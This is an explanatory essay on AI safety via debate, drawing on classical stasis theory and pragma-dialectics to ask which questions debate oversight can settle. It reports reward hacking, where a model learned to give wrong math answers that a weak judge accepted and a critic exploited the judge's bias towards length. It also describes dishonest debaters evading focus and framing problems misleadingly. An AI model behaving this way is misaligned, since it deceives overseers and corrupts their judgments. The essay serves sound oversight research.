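# Argumentation theory and AI debate: when oversight by debate can settle vague or contested questions

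## What is AI debate, and why might the question matter as much as the arguments?

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may know far less than either of them, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is a form of scalable oversight, which covers any method that lets people or weaker systems supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check.

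Research on AI debate has mostly concerned the arguments: whether a judge can follow them, whether a liar can win, and how long the debate has to run. The question being debated has received less attention, but a protocol that works well on "How many primes are there below a trillion?" may fail on "Is a man of 180 centimetres tall?" without anyone noticing.

### The oversight problem

Developers train AI systems partly on human approval. In the usual technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a system's outputs, and training makes the system produce more outputs like those rated highly. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that when people can't, training yields models that merely sound truthful.

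A program can check the results of some tasks by comparing a numerical answer with the right one or running code against a set of tests. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that can't be checked this way, in which an AI agent carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent has to make many small decisions, each with several plausible options, and meet requirements that nobody wrote down, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would find it hard to judge the finished paper by reading it.

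### How the game works

In a debate, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. During training, this reward makes the kind of play that won more likely in later debates. After training, the developers can skip the argument and use the system's opening answer.

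In the 2018 version, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. In experiments, researchers usually assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one. They call the first debater honest and the second dishonest, but these labels describe the assigned side, not the model's disposition.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer, and this may well convince the judge. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side resigns because it no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind.

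The full case for either place would have to cover beaches, prices, the weather in February, and alternatives such as Hawaii, among much else. The debaters instead follow a single line of attack and reply through the tree of possible arguments. If both are strong debaters, the outcome of that line is evidence about the whole tree. Go works the same way. A novice cannot tell whether a given move was good, but can watch two experts play on from it and count the score at the end.

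All of this assumes, as Irving and colleagues state outright, that in the debate game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A game they played informally with people best shows why they hope this is true. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a photograph that the judge cannot see. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat, and Bob says it shows a dog. Alice points to a small rectangle and says that the cat's green eye is at its centre. Bob can't admit to an eye, so he calls it a blade of grass. Alice answers that there should then be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle too, and Bob needs another lie to protect the last one. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel. Alice may reveal one pixel to the judge, and nobody can fake it. The honest player usually won. Irving and colleagues say that whether the premise holds in other settings is an empirical question. If it fails in some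 setting, training there will produce better liars.

The same narrowing works on questions far too large for the judge to check directly. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2^40, which is a little over a trillion, and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. Together these fix her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it in the same way. After forty rounds a single number remains, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

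Irving and colleagues proved a formal version of this intuition by replacing the human judge with an algorithm. The algorithm reads what the debaters give it and returns true or false in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a judge can decide only comparatively easy questions. If one AI system can give it a solution to check, it can decide the questions in the class NP. If two debaters can answer each other for a polynomial number of rounds, and both play optimally, it can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. One such problem is determining which player wins a turn-limited game of Go.

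The proposers offered this as an analogy, not a forecast. Li and colleagues note that the debaters in the theorem have unlimited computing power, which real debaters lack. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls it "tempting" to infer that a human judge could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems, and argues that research on oversight should centre on learning. The theorem also assumes that the judge always returns a definite true or false, and this assumption matters more for this report.

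To test whether a second debater helps, experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, a setup that Michael and colleagues devised. The judge sees two possible answers but talks to only one expert, who argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The judge can question this consultant for as many rounds as seem useful before deciding. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, since an ordinary model may mislead people now and then, while the consultant does so on purpose half the time. The even split also gives the judge no reason to favour either answer at the start, just as in a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as this judge, since one model argues and nobody argues back.

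### What argumentation theory studies

Argumentation theory studies how people give and ask for reasons to support or challenge a claim, especially when they disagree. A quarrel made up only of insults falls largely outside the field. Philosophers, legal scholars, linguists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists all work on it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021). They describe how people argue and set standards for how people ought to argue. Lewinski and Mohammed (2016) connect the setting of standards to the notion of a reason, since in ordinary usage reasons are already good or bad.

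Two strands of argumentation theory bear on AI debate. One is stasis theory, which Greek and Roman teachers of rhetoric developed largely with the courts in mind. It is a method for finding the issue (*stasis*), the exact point on which two parties disagree and which the judge must decide. If a defendant admits a killing but says it was lawful, the issue is whether he had the right to kill. Hermogenes, a later theorist, also drew up tests for questions that lack an issue, which argument cannot settle however well both sides speak.

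Pragma-dialectics is much younger. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst began developing it in the Netherlands in the 1970s. It describes an ideal exchange, called a critical discussion, in which the parties follow ten rules to try to resolve a disagreement on its merits. It treats fallacies as violations of those rules.

*Canons of Rhetoric*, a teaching page on stasis theory, puts the ancient advice bluntly: "No agreement as to the issue, no end to the argument." An AI debate, however, always ends at the turn limit. The judge then names a winner and the winner gets the reward, whether or not the two sides were ever arguing about the same thing.

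### Controversial questions and badly formed ones

Many questions that divide people still have an answer. *Canons of Rhetoric* gives the example of whether marriage is more popular now than it was a hundred years ago. It calls this a well-formed issue because people may disagree about it, but if they accept marriage records as the measure, a simple comparison will satisfy them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, built their debates around disagreements of this kind. One of their topics is supersonic aviation, where the mistaken belief is that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Someone may hold that belief confidently and argue for it at length, but the historical record shows that it is false. A question like this is contested, in the sense that people disagree about it, but it has a ground truth, an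 answer that the experimenters know to be correct and can score verdicts against.

Other questions have no settled answer because of their wording or because of what people want, and these two causes need different remedies.

An ambiguous expression has two or more distinct meanings. "Is there a bat in the shed?" may be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, so one debater can say yes and the other no, and both can be right. The disagreement ends once somebody says which meaning they had in mind. Ambiguity can also matter in serious disputes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) mentions Smith v. United States, an American case over whether a penalty for "using" a firearm in a crime covered a weapon that someone had exchanged for drugs. AI debaters can introduce ambiguity without intending to deceive. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep its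 reasoning consistent with its assigned stance, because models fine-tuned to be truthful might otherwise converge on one position and leave the judge to choose between two phrasings of it.

Vagueness is harder to get rid of. A vague expression has one meaning, but it has borderline cases, such as the man of 180 centimetres, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness*, whether to call him tall "has no absolute answer", and people asked whether an elevator is a vehicle disagree with one another and answer inconsistently themselves. Measuring the man again won't help, since everybody may already agree on his height. Suppose the prime-counting game is played with tall men instead. Alice states how many live in a city, Bob challenges one half of the list, and they keep splitting it until one name remains.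 Both have followed the rules, but the name belongs to a man of 180 centimetres. The judge can settle the debate only if a cut-off is stipulated, and the debate is then about the stipulated meaning of "tall", not the ordinary one.

(Scholars don't all draw the boundary in the same place. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes vagueness in words as a form of ambiguity, on the ground that a vague word has many possible sharper versions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy keeps the two apart, and for debate the separation is useful, because a speaker who says "bat" normally has one of the two meanings in mind, while a speaker who says "tall" has usually not chosen a cut-off at all.)

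Underspecification means that a clear expression leaves out a detail the answer depends on. If Jane has three sisters and one of them is a doctor, "Is Jane's sister a doctor?" has no definite answer until somebody specifies which sister. People often call this ambiguity, but "sister" means the same thing for all three women. Often only the person who asked the question can supply the missing detail.

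Better wording and fuller information may both fail to settle a dispute over values. Suppose a couple choosing between Alaska and Bali agree about the temperatures, the fares and the passport, but one wants to see glaciers and the other wants to swim. No further fact about Bali will determine whose wish should count for more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related distinction between theoretical arguments, which support a verifiable claim, and practical arguments, which justify the value of a course of action. The couple need practical arguments, which may help them, for instance by bringing out a consideration they both care about, but nobody has a correct answer to check their choice against.

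Real questions tend to mix these. The vacation question leaves out the budget and the season, "best" is vague, and for a couple the answer depends partly on values. The passport, though, is a matter of fact, and one debater is wrong about it. Irving and colleagues conclude that debate finds the best destination if the judge can rank any two destinations. That condition is demanding because it assumes the judge already has a settled standard of comparison. Given that standard, only fact-finding remains, and debate may be very good at that.

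Sometimes the parties can agree on such a standard in advance. Li and colleagues give an example from social science, where the claim that a statistical assumption is "justified" sounds like a matter of taste. They suppose everyone agrees at the outset that the assumption counts as justified if a majority of the correct published papers in the area support it. The debaters can then argue about particular papers. Some vagueness remains, since a judge must still decide whether a given paper is correct and whether it supports the claim, but those are smaller questions.

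### What the reward reinforces

A debate tracks the truth if it makes the judge more likely to pick the correct answer, whichever side that is. Suppose instead that judges tend to favour whoever speaks second, a bias that Carro and colleagues cite as their reason for having debaters write simultaneously. Such judges will do very well when the honest debater speaks second and badly when the order is reversed. Because their verdicts follow the speaking order, a run of correct ones would not show that the debate tracks the truth.

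The definition also assumes that there is a correct answer to pick. When there isn't one, the judge still picks a winner, and training still rewards whatever that debater did. In the prime-counting game, the debater with the right numbers reliably wins, so training rewards accuracy, as intended. In a debate over whether a man of 180 centimetres is tall, neither debater can win by being right. The winner may be the one who got the judge to compare the man with jockeys before the other mentioned basketball players, or the one who wrote more confidently. Over many thousands of such debates, training would reinforce these skills, and the model would then use them on questions that do have answers.

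Something like this happens even when the questions are sound. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as the judge. When the model submitted solutions without debate, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, a form of reward hacking. Adding a critic to argue against each solution largely prevented this. But in early runs without a word limit, the critiques kept getting longer until the critic won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to at most 150 words.

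They could see both failures because mathematics problems have known answers, which they kept out of the debate training and used only for measurement. Kenton and colleagues list "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks that most need this kind of oversight. On those tasks, researchers could not tell from a rising reward whether the model was giving better advice or had learned what the judge likes to hear.

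One remedy would be to let a debater object to the question. Irving and colleagues come close to this when they say judges should reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. For example, Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. They also warn that debate is useless if pleading ignorance always wins, and that designers may have no way to tell when a debater should have pleaded ignorance but didn't. Experiments that assign each debater one of two answers usually remove this option. If one debater must argue that the man is tall and the other that he isn't, neither gains anything by pointing out that he is a borderline case.

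## When is a question fit to be debated?

Students of rhetoric in the Roman Empire practised on invented court cases, which worked only if both accuser and accused had something to say. Their teachers therefore needed a way to tell beforehand whether a case gave the two sides enough to argue about. People who choose questions for AI debates need the same thing. The stakes are higher for them, because a model trained on thousands of questions unfit for debate picks up bad habits, whereas a student given an unfit case lost only an afternoon.

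Hermagoras of Temnos drew up the first formal plan for finding the issue in a dispute, in the second century BC. His treatise is lost, and scholars have rebuilt his system from about sixty quotations in later writers, according to Nadeau (1959), in *Classical Systems of Stases in Greek*. Some three centuries later, Hermogenes wrote *On Stasis*, a dense handbook. The Greek word *stasis* suggests standing still. Charney (2022), in *Stasis*, contrasts it with the movement of an argument, which continues until the opponent refuses to yield.

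### Following charge and reply

In *Institutio Oratoria* (Butler's 1920 translation), Quintilian describes how he used to find the point where the two sides disagreed when he prepared a case. He imagined the prosecutor's opening claim and considered whether the defence would admit it. If it would, there was nothing to argue about yet, so he considered whether the prosecutor would admit the defence's answer, and continued in this way until he reached a claim that the other side would not admit.

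His example is a homicide. The prosecutor says that the defendant killed a man. The defendant admits it, but adds that the law allows the killing of an adulterer together with his lover. The prosecutor has to admit this too, because nobody doubts what the law is. But the prosecutor denies that the pair were adulterers and the defendant insists that they were, so the issue is a question of fact.

The same killing can also raise other issues. If the prosecutor grants the adultery but says that the defendant had no right to kill anyone because he was an exile, the issue is one of law. If the defendant denies the killing, the issue arises at the first step. Testimony from a servant who saw the couple in bed might decide the trial if the adultery is in doubt, but it wouldn't help settle a dispute over an exile's rights.

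When a defendant admits an act but justifies it, the two sides usually need a second round of argument. *The substructure of stasis-theory from Hermagoras to Hermogenes* (Heath 1994) lays out Cicero's early analysis of the case of Orestes, who killed his mother. Orestes says that he killed her justly. This raises the question of whether he did, which is too broad to be much use to a jury. Orestes explains that she had killed his father. The prosecutor replies that even so, her own son should not have been the one to kill her. The jury now has a point it can decide, which is whether it was right for Orestes to kill his mother because she had killed his father. Greek theorists had separate terms for the broad question and for the later point for judgment. In AI debate, "Is this answer correct?" is a question of the first kind.

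Much of arguing a case is conceding the points that don't decide it. Charney imagines prosecuting a neighbour for stealing a bicycle. The neighbour can grant that the bicycle existed, that it is now in her garage and even that somebody stole it, and argue only that the thief was someone else. Abraham Lincoln did this habitually as a trial lawyer. One opponent recalled that Lincoln would readily concede point after point, and that the other side noticed too late that he had kept the only one that mattered.

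Designers can build the same procedure into an AI debate. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports on work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, in which people stood in for the AI debaters. Under the rules the researchers came to favour, each debater makes a short argument and attaches objections to the other's. Each debater then concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument. If any challenged objections remain, the next round covers only one of them, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

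This is close to Quintilian's method, with a limit on the number of steps. But Quintilian was looking for the disagreement that mattered, and the OpenAI rules include no method for choosing among several disputed objections. As a precaution, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Once Hermogenes knows that the parties disagree, he works through a fixed series of checks to find out what kind of disagreement they have. He first asks whether the act is clear. If someone catches a man burying a freshly killed corpse in a lonely spot, it is clear that he buried the body but not that he killed the person, so the court has to infer the killing from the burial. Hermogenes calls this an issue of conjecture, meaning a question of fact.

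When the act is clear, the parties may still disagree about what to call it, which makes the issue one of definition. Hermogenes gives the example of a man who steals private property from a temple. The law punishes temple-robbery with death and ordinary theft with repayment of twice the value. The prosecutor calls the man a temple-robber, but the man says he is a thief. Nobody disputes what he took or where he took it from, so witnesses can't settle the case. The two sides disagree about whether "temple-robbery" covers taking property that was in a temple but wasn't sacred. Hermogenes says that if the property had been sacred, there would be nothing left to investigate.

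If the description is settled as well, the remaining issue is quality, meaning whether the act was just, lawful or advantageous. Some of these disputes are about how to interpret a written rule. In one example, the law makes it a capital offence for a foreigner to climb the city walls, and during a siege a foreigner climbs them and fights heroically for the city. The prosecutor relies on the letter of the law and the defendant on its intent.

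Objection, the last kind, concerns whether the court should hear the case at all. For example, a man acquitted of homicide later consults an oracle, and the god replies that he gives no oracles to murderers. His accusers charge him again, and he answers that the law forbids a second trial on the same charge. Hermagoras asked a similar question, which Nadeau paraphrases as whether there should be any formal action and, if so, whether this particular body should take it.

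The order saves work because, if the court finds that the man in the lonely spot killed nobody, it need never decide whether the killing was murder or whether he had a good excuse. Objection is an exception, since Hermogenes lists it last but a court has to deal with it first.

Ancient experts did not always agree on how to classify a case. Quintilian reports that Cornelius Celsus put the temple theft under the same heading as questions of fact, since one can investigate whether sacrilege took place both when a man denies taking anything and when he admits taking private money. Heath describes a case under a law that lets a husband kill any adulterer he catches with his wife. The husband in this case has killed a eunuch whom he discovered in her bed. Hermogenes took the issue to be whether a eunuch's incomplete adultery counts as adultery, while others thought the husband's appeal to the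 law was enough to make it an issue of quality. These specialists applied much the same scheme to agreed facts and still disagreed, so researchers who sort debate questions into types should expect some disagreement too. Mislabelling a question does little harm by itself and matters far less than whether both debaters answer the same question.

(Hermogenes also thinks that an ambiguous text can give rise to a perfectly good issue. A father of two sons, Leon and Pantaleon, leaves his property to "pantaleon", which a reader can take as one son's name or divide into *panta Leon*, "everything to Leon". A jury can look for signs of what the father meant.)

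### Questions that lack an issue

Hermogenes sets three conditions for a question to be fit for debate. The court must have a person or an act to judge, and preferably both. Each side must have persuasive arguments that differ from the other side's and have some force as proof. The verdict must be neither obvious nor prejudged, but the court must be able to reach one. A question that fails any of these conditions lacks issue, and he lists eight ways this can happen.

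A question is one-sided if only one party has a strong case. Suppose a brothel keeper lets in ten drunk young men, catches them in a trap he has prepared and kills them. He has no serious defence to a charge of homicide.

In a wholly equivalent question, each side has exactly the same case as the other. For example, two rich young men with beautiful wives each catch the other coming out of his house, and they accuse each other of adultery. Whatever one says against his rival also counts against himself. Hermogenes points out that the question becomes debatable if one of the men is poor. The acts still match, but the persons differ, which gives the speakers a difference to argue from.

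In one example of a reversible question, a man demands repayment of a loan with interest, and the other man says that the money was only a deposit, on which he owes no interest. Then the assembly cancels all debts. The first man now says that the money was a deposit, which must be returned, and the second says that it was a loan, so he owes nothing. Each has adopted the argument he was attacking, and neither can use it without refuting himself.

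Hermogenes calls a question insoluble if no answer to it can be upheld. For example, Alexander dreams that he should not trust dreams, and asks for advice. If his advisers tell him to trust the dream, he must distrust it, and if they tell him to distrust it, he has no reason to distrust it.

A question is uncircumstantial if it gives the two sides nothing to argue from. In the example "A man disinherits his son for no cause," neither father nor son can make a case because no motive or history is given.

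The other three classes have more to do with the taste and history of the time. Hermogenes rules out the implausible (Socrates as a brothel-keeper), the impossible (Apollo telling a lie) and the disreputable (a man who hires out his wife as a prostitute and sues a client for the fee). He adds that his classification may not be exhaustive. Hermagoras had listed only four classes: questions with too little evidence, questions with evenly balanced evidence, one-sided questions, and questions on which it is hard or impossible to reach a conclusion.

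Several of these defects can easily occur in questions for AI systems. "Which of these two programs is better?" is wholly equivalent if the programs differ only in their variable names. A question about the judge's own verdict may be insoluble. For example, a judge asked "Will the judge answer no to this question?" is wrong whether the answer given is yes or no. Uncircumstantial questions are probably the most common, because they are easy to write in haste. "Is this drug safe?" leaves out the patient, the dose and the disease.

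Hermogenes was more tolerant of some cases that came close to lacking issue, which he said teachers used as exercises. In one of them, a woman shows her husband a secret way to reach a tyrant. He kills the tyrant and then accuses her of adultery, since nobody else had been able to find the way in. Whatever the evidence shows, a jury is unlikely to convict the woman who made the killing possible, which is hard to reconcile with Hermogenes' own condition that the verdict must not be prejudged. A hostile jury may still be useful practice for a speaker. It is less useful for training a debater by reward, because if the judge has decided in advance, the reward doesn't depend on the quality of the debater's arguments.

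### Debatable questions and true answers

Hermogenes didn't mean his test to pick out questions with true answers. He says near the beginning that rhetoric deals with disputes under the laws and customs of a particular people, whatever those are, and doesn't investigate what is "really and universally just". The temple theft meets all his conditions, since both sides have a respectable argument and the jury can reach a verdict. But there may be no correct answer until the jury gives one, so even a careful verdict in an AI debate over the same case might have no ground truth to match.

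His exclusion of one-sided questions seems to put him at odds with AI debate altogether. A question that one side nearly always wins would disappoint a rhetoric teacher, but training by debate is meant to make the honest debater win, and the more often the better.

The two aims are compatible only if the question is one-sided in fact but not obviously so to the judge. The case of the man with the corpse shows that this is possible. He either killed the victim or didn't, but the burial is evidence against him even if he is innocent, because innocent people seldom bury bodies in lonely places. So both sides can have arguments with some force although only one is right. Questions of fact meet both Hermogenes' requirements and those of AI debate, which is a good reason to begin experiments with them.

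Barnes and colleagues arrived at much the same position from the practical side. They wanted debates after which judges would pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, having spent at most ten minutes on the transcript. After trying several kinds of question they settled on puzzles from a book called *Thinking Physics*. One concerns an ice cube with a large air bubble inside, floating in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs next to nothing.)

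They listed six properties of an ideal question:

- Smart, attentive judges often get it wrong, while the debaters reliably get it right.
- The experimenters can understand the problem fairly well.
- No simple, knock-down argument gives the answer.
- It doesn't need much formal mathematics.
- The debaters know the answer because they understand the problem, and not only because they have observed what happens.
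- For anyone who understands the problem, there is clearly one right answer.

Hermogenes' requirement that the verdict not be obvious resembles the demand that judges often get the question wrong, and a knock-down argument would leave the other side with as little to say as the brothel-keeper. The limit on mathematics has a different purpose. The team was already fairly confident that debate would work for formal proofs and wanted to study fuzzier reasoning. Hermogenes does not require a question to have one right answer, only that the jury be able to reach a verdict.

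The requirement that debaters understand the problem came from a failure with a question about slinkies, the coiled toy springs. Videos show beyond doubt how a slinky behaves in a certain situation, so the question had a correct answer. But neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a compelling explanation of why it behaves that way, so the honest debater could say little more than that somebody had filmed it.

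Charney reports George Pullman's analysis of the Senate hearings on Clarence Thomas's appointment to the US Supreme Court, where senators had to consider whether certain acts of sexual harassment had taken place. That question had a definite answer, but in Pullman's account the witnesses were equally credible and no other evidence was available, so the debate stalled there and other questions about Thomas's fitness went largely unexamined. Hermagoras would have called the evidence balanced. In the photograph game, by contrast, Alice could reveal a pixel that nobody could fake. If two AI systems disagree about something only they have observed, and neither can show the judge evidence that can't be faked, the judge is in the senators' position.

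A single right answer was hard to guarantee even for physics puzzles. Several questions looked promising until the team tried to build the dishonest case and found that the question was underspecified and that there was, in their words, "a pretty reasonable case for a different answer." For example, if the ice cube floats in seawater, the level rises slightly as it melts, because fresh meltwater takes up more room than the salt water the ice had displaced. If the question specifies only "water", a debater has some room to argue for "rise".

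Barnes and colleagues hoped they could often fix such questions by changing the set-up. Their experience also suggests a simple test for question writers, which is to try hard to defend the wrong answer before using a question. Rereading the question is a poor substitute, because people who already know the intended answer tend to fill in missing details without noticing.

The test has a weakness, however, because a good case for the second answer may mean either that the question is open or that somebody is good at defending falsehoods. The OpenAI team could tell which, because they could study the physics for as long as they liked. Supervisors of a system that knows far more than they do could not, but they could add details to the question and see whether both cases still hold up. If the argument for "rise" fails once the question specifies fresh water, the question was underspecified.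 But if both cases hold up under every detail that anyone thinks to add, the supervisors still don't know whether the question has no answer or a debater is very good at defending a false one.

### Who decides what the dispute is about?

Ancient theorists disagreed about where the issue in a case lies, though so far it has sounded like something already there to be found. Heath reports that, according to Cicero, Hermagoras located the issue in the defendant's first reply. Others located it in the clash between the charge and the reply, or in the question that the clash produces. Cicero wavered between the last two views in his youth, and near the end of his life went back to the one he had attributed to Hermagoras. Michael Hoppmann, who regards stasis as the backbone of rhetorical theory, argues that modern rhetoricians increasingly pass over the problem of how to understand it.

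Where the issue lies affects how much power the debaters have. If it lies in the reply, the defendant can choose it. The man accused of homicide decides whether the trial will be about his whereabouts or about his wife's lover. In *Staseis*, Hietanen complains that modern versions of the theory reduce it to four perspectives that anyone can take on any problem, and he prefers to understand the four as strategies for a defence. Quintilian held that a case may contain several issues but that one of them is the point "on which the whole matter turns". If he is right, both parties can be mistaken about what they should be arguing about, and an observer can notice the mistake.

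Speakers have exploited this uncertainty. Könczöl (2024), in *Aristotle on the Analysis of Legal Debates*, notes that orators could draw on issue theory to help get the audience to see a dispute their way. The modern theorist Jean Goodwin goes further and holds that arguers create issues: "an issue arises when we make an issue of it" (quoted in *"The Issue" in Argumentation Practice and Theory*, 2002). To do so, an arguer has to make the matter definite enough for the situation and show that it is worth arguing about.

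The same paper describes student discussions in which the issue on the board, the issue people were discussing and the issue somebody thought they should be discussing could all be different. In a class on capital punishment, a student brought up a law that lets householders shoot intruders. Others were interested, but a discussion leader used the authority the course had given leaders over the topic to rule that it was not the issue. At the school board meetings in the same study, a father protested that his daughter's school had kept her science project, about adults' and children's preferences for black and white Barbie dolls, out of its science fair. Speakers at the next meeting disputed whether the issue was race, free speech or what suits young children.

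An AI debate can easily resemble the school board meeting. Barnes and colleagues found that in free-form debates the dishonest debater often ignored requests to focus on one part of the argument and steered the discussion away from weak points. It could also set the framework by breaking the problem down in the wrong way, then making claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. The honest debater then had to spend its turns attacking that framework, which seemed to go worse than when it presented a constructive argument first. Fixing the question doesn't prevent this, because the debaters still choose which subquestions to argue about.

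### Arguing past each other

Sometimes the two sides address different questions even though neither is trying to steer the debate. The textbook *Introduction to Stasis Theory* uses the American dispute over abortion as its example. One side says that abortion is murder, and the other says that women have a right to choose what happens to their own bodies. Neither statement denies the other, so each side can go on supporting its own indefinitely.

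Kock (2011), in *Generalizing Stasis Theory for Everyday Use*, tries to make the ancient system useful for disputes of this kind. Courts have written laws, but political debaters appeal to many kinds of norm, including justice, advantage, honour and common sense. Kock therefore replaces the laws in the ancient system with norms, and sorts disagreements by how the facts and the norms fail to match. People may dispute the facts. A case may be so new that no norm clearly covers it, as with cloning. A norm may apply but be vague, or be so strict that its wording departs from its purpose. Two norms may conflict. Or everyone may accept the norm while one side pleads exceptional circumstances, as Danes did after the Second World War to justify the killing of informers during the German occupation.

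Debaters need to argue each type of dispute differently. A dispute about facts requires evidence. When a norm is vague, debaters have to argue that it does or doesn't cover the case. When two norms conflict, both are usually relevant, so each side has to show why its own norm should weigh more in this case.

Kock's best illustration is a 2008 newspaper debate over the cartoons of Muhammad a Danish paper had published three years earlier. The editor Tøger Seidenfaden argued that they gratuitously insulted a minority in Denmark, most of whom wanted to live there peacefully. The academic Frederik Stjernfelt argued that they belonged to a worldwide struggle for free speech. Kock thinks that both men probably valued free speech and consideration for minorities, and that they disagreed about which should take priority in this case. Neither said so. They argued about different subjects instead,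 which gave readers little help in deciding between them.

Kock expects debaters to argue about fewer things once they have found the real disagreement. He doesn't expect them to agree, and he thinks reasonable people may go on ranking values differently. There is some evidence that audiences reward a narrower argument. In a study of televised political debates, Kock and two colleagues found that debaters who relied on a single ground did significantly better in audience votes than those who offered several separate ones. But votes measure persuasion, and a dishonest AI debater could also learn to concentrate on a single ground, presumably the one where it looked strongest.

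### One question divided into four

The word "safe" is a good example of this. Charney discusses a magazine article by Michael Castleman, who overheard a woman outside a San Francisco coffee shop say that the neighbourhood was safe enough for a single woman to go out alone after dark. Castleman, a devoted reader of the local police column, thought this was wishful thinking. In a typical month, the area's hundred blocks had a few burglaries and car thefts, one or two muggings or sexual assaults, and half a dozen acts of vandalism. The woman could accept all of those figures and still call the neighbourhood safe. Castleman agreed that it was a decent place to raise a family.

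Suppose an online shop has an AI agent rewrite the code that retries failed card payments, and two debaters argue over the question "Is this code change safe to deploy?" Alice says yes, because the old code lost fifty good payments in every million, the new code loses five, and engineers can restore the old version within a minute. Bob says no, because if a bank's confirmation arrives late, the new code retries the payment and charges the customer twice. Alice answers that the old code was failing customers every day. Bob answers that the shop has promised never to take money without permission, and that the payments team hasn't seen the change.

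Everything Alice and Bob say may be true, because neither has denied anything the other said. When the turns run out, the judge has to choose between fewer lost payments and a customer who pays twice, and may well choose whichever is easier to picture.

Following charge and reply makes Alice and Bob address the same question. Bob charges that a late confirmation causes a second payment, and Alice must admit or deny it. If she denies it, the issue is one of fact, and an engineer can settle it by running the code with a delayed confirmation and checking the account for a second payment. Her point about restoring the old version doesn't answer this charge, though it may help her later, since restoring it limits the harm once somebody notices the problem.

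Suppose the test shows that Bob is right, and that about one customer in a million pays twice and gets an automatic refund the next day. The shop's release rules forbid any change that causes "loss of customer funds". Alice says money returned within a day isn't lost, and Bob says it is lost until it comes back. They agree on what the code does, as the parties agreed on what the temple thief did, so further testing won't settle their disagreement. If the rules define the phrase or the shop has ruled on a similar case before, one of them is right. Otherwise the judge has to decide what the rule will mean from now on.

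If the change doesn't break the rule, it may still be unacceptable. Forty-five rescued payments have to be weighed against one double charge, and the answer depends partly on how much a shop should care about a customer whose rent bounces for a day. As with the couple choosing between Alaska and Bali, no further fact will settle how many rescued payments outweigh a double charge, unless the shop has already decided.

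Bob's remark about the payments team raised a different kind of issue. It was an objection in the ancient sense, that perhaps this judge shouldn't be deciding at all. *Persuasive Figures* (Just and Gabrielsen, 2023) widens this kind of issue to cover the criteria for judgment as well as the choice of court. Its Danish examples include people who responded to figures on house prices by saying that prices were the wrong thing to look at. Bob could likewise say that a count of failed payments is the wrong measure of safety for a system that handles other people's money. The judge should hear objections like these before spending any time on the tests.

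Once the debaters have separated these issues, a developer can see which verdicts are worth rewarding. Whether there was a double payment has a ground truth, and so does the meaning of "loss" if the shop has defined it. The verdict on acceptability may be thoughtful and useful to the shop, but rewarding it as correct would reward Alice or Bob for persuading the judge.

A debater can mislead the judge by choosing how to divide the question. Alice might propose to split it into whether the new code loses fewer payments and whether engineers can restore the old version quickly. The answer to both is yes, and a judge who accepts her list will conclude that the change is safe without hearing about the customer who pays twice. Bob therefore needs a turn to challenge the list before the debate begins, and the judge needs the power to add to it.

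## Which rules of reasonable discussion does an AI debate keep, and which does it break?

Giving Bob a turn to challenge Alice's list before the debate starts is routine in a critical discussion, the pragma-dialectical model of reasonable argument. Before either party argues for anything, they settle what they already agree on and how they will proceed. AI debates usually skip this step. They also depart from the model in other ways, only some of which are harmless.

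### How a critical discussion runs

*Putting Pragma-Dialectics into Practice*, by van Eemeren and Garssen, describes how they teach the pragma-dialectical model to students. In one example, the protagonist says that paper cups should replace Styrofoam ones and has to defend that standpoint. The antagonist can doubt it without claiming that Styrofoam is better.

The disagreement emerges in the confrontation stage. In the opening stage, the two decide who will defend what, and which facts and rules they both accept (perhaps that the environment matters more here than the price). In the argumentation stage, the protagonist gives reasons, such as that paper is biodegradable, and the antagonist questions them, perhaps by pointing out that paper comes from trees. In the concluding stage, they work out together whether the defence has succeeded. Real arguments seldom follow these stages so neatly,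 and people leave most of the opening stage unspoken.

A difference of opinion counts as resolved only if the protagonist gives up the standpoint or the antagonist stops doubting it. A court's verdict settles a dispute without resolving the difference of opinion, because both parties may still think what they thought before.

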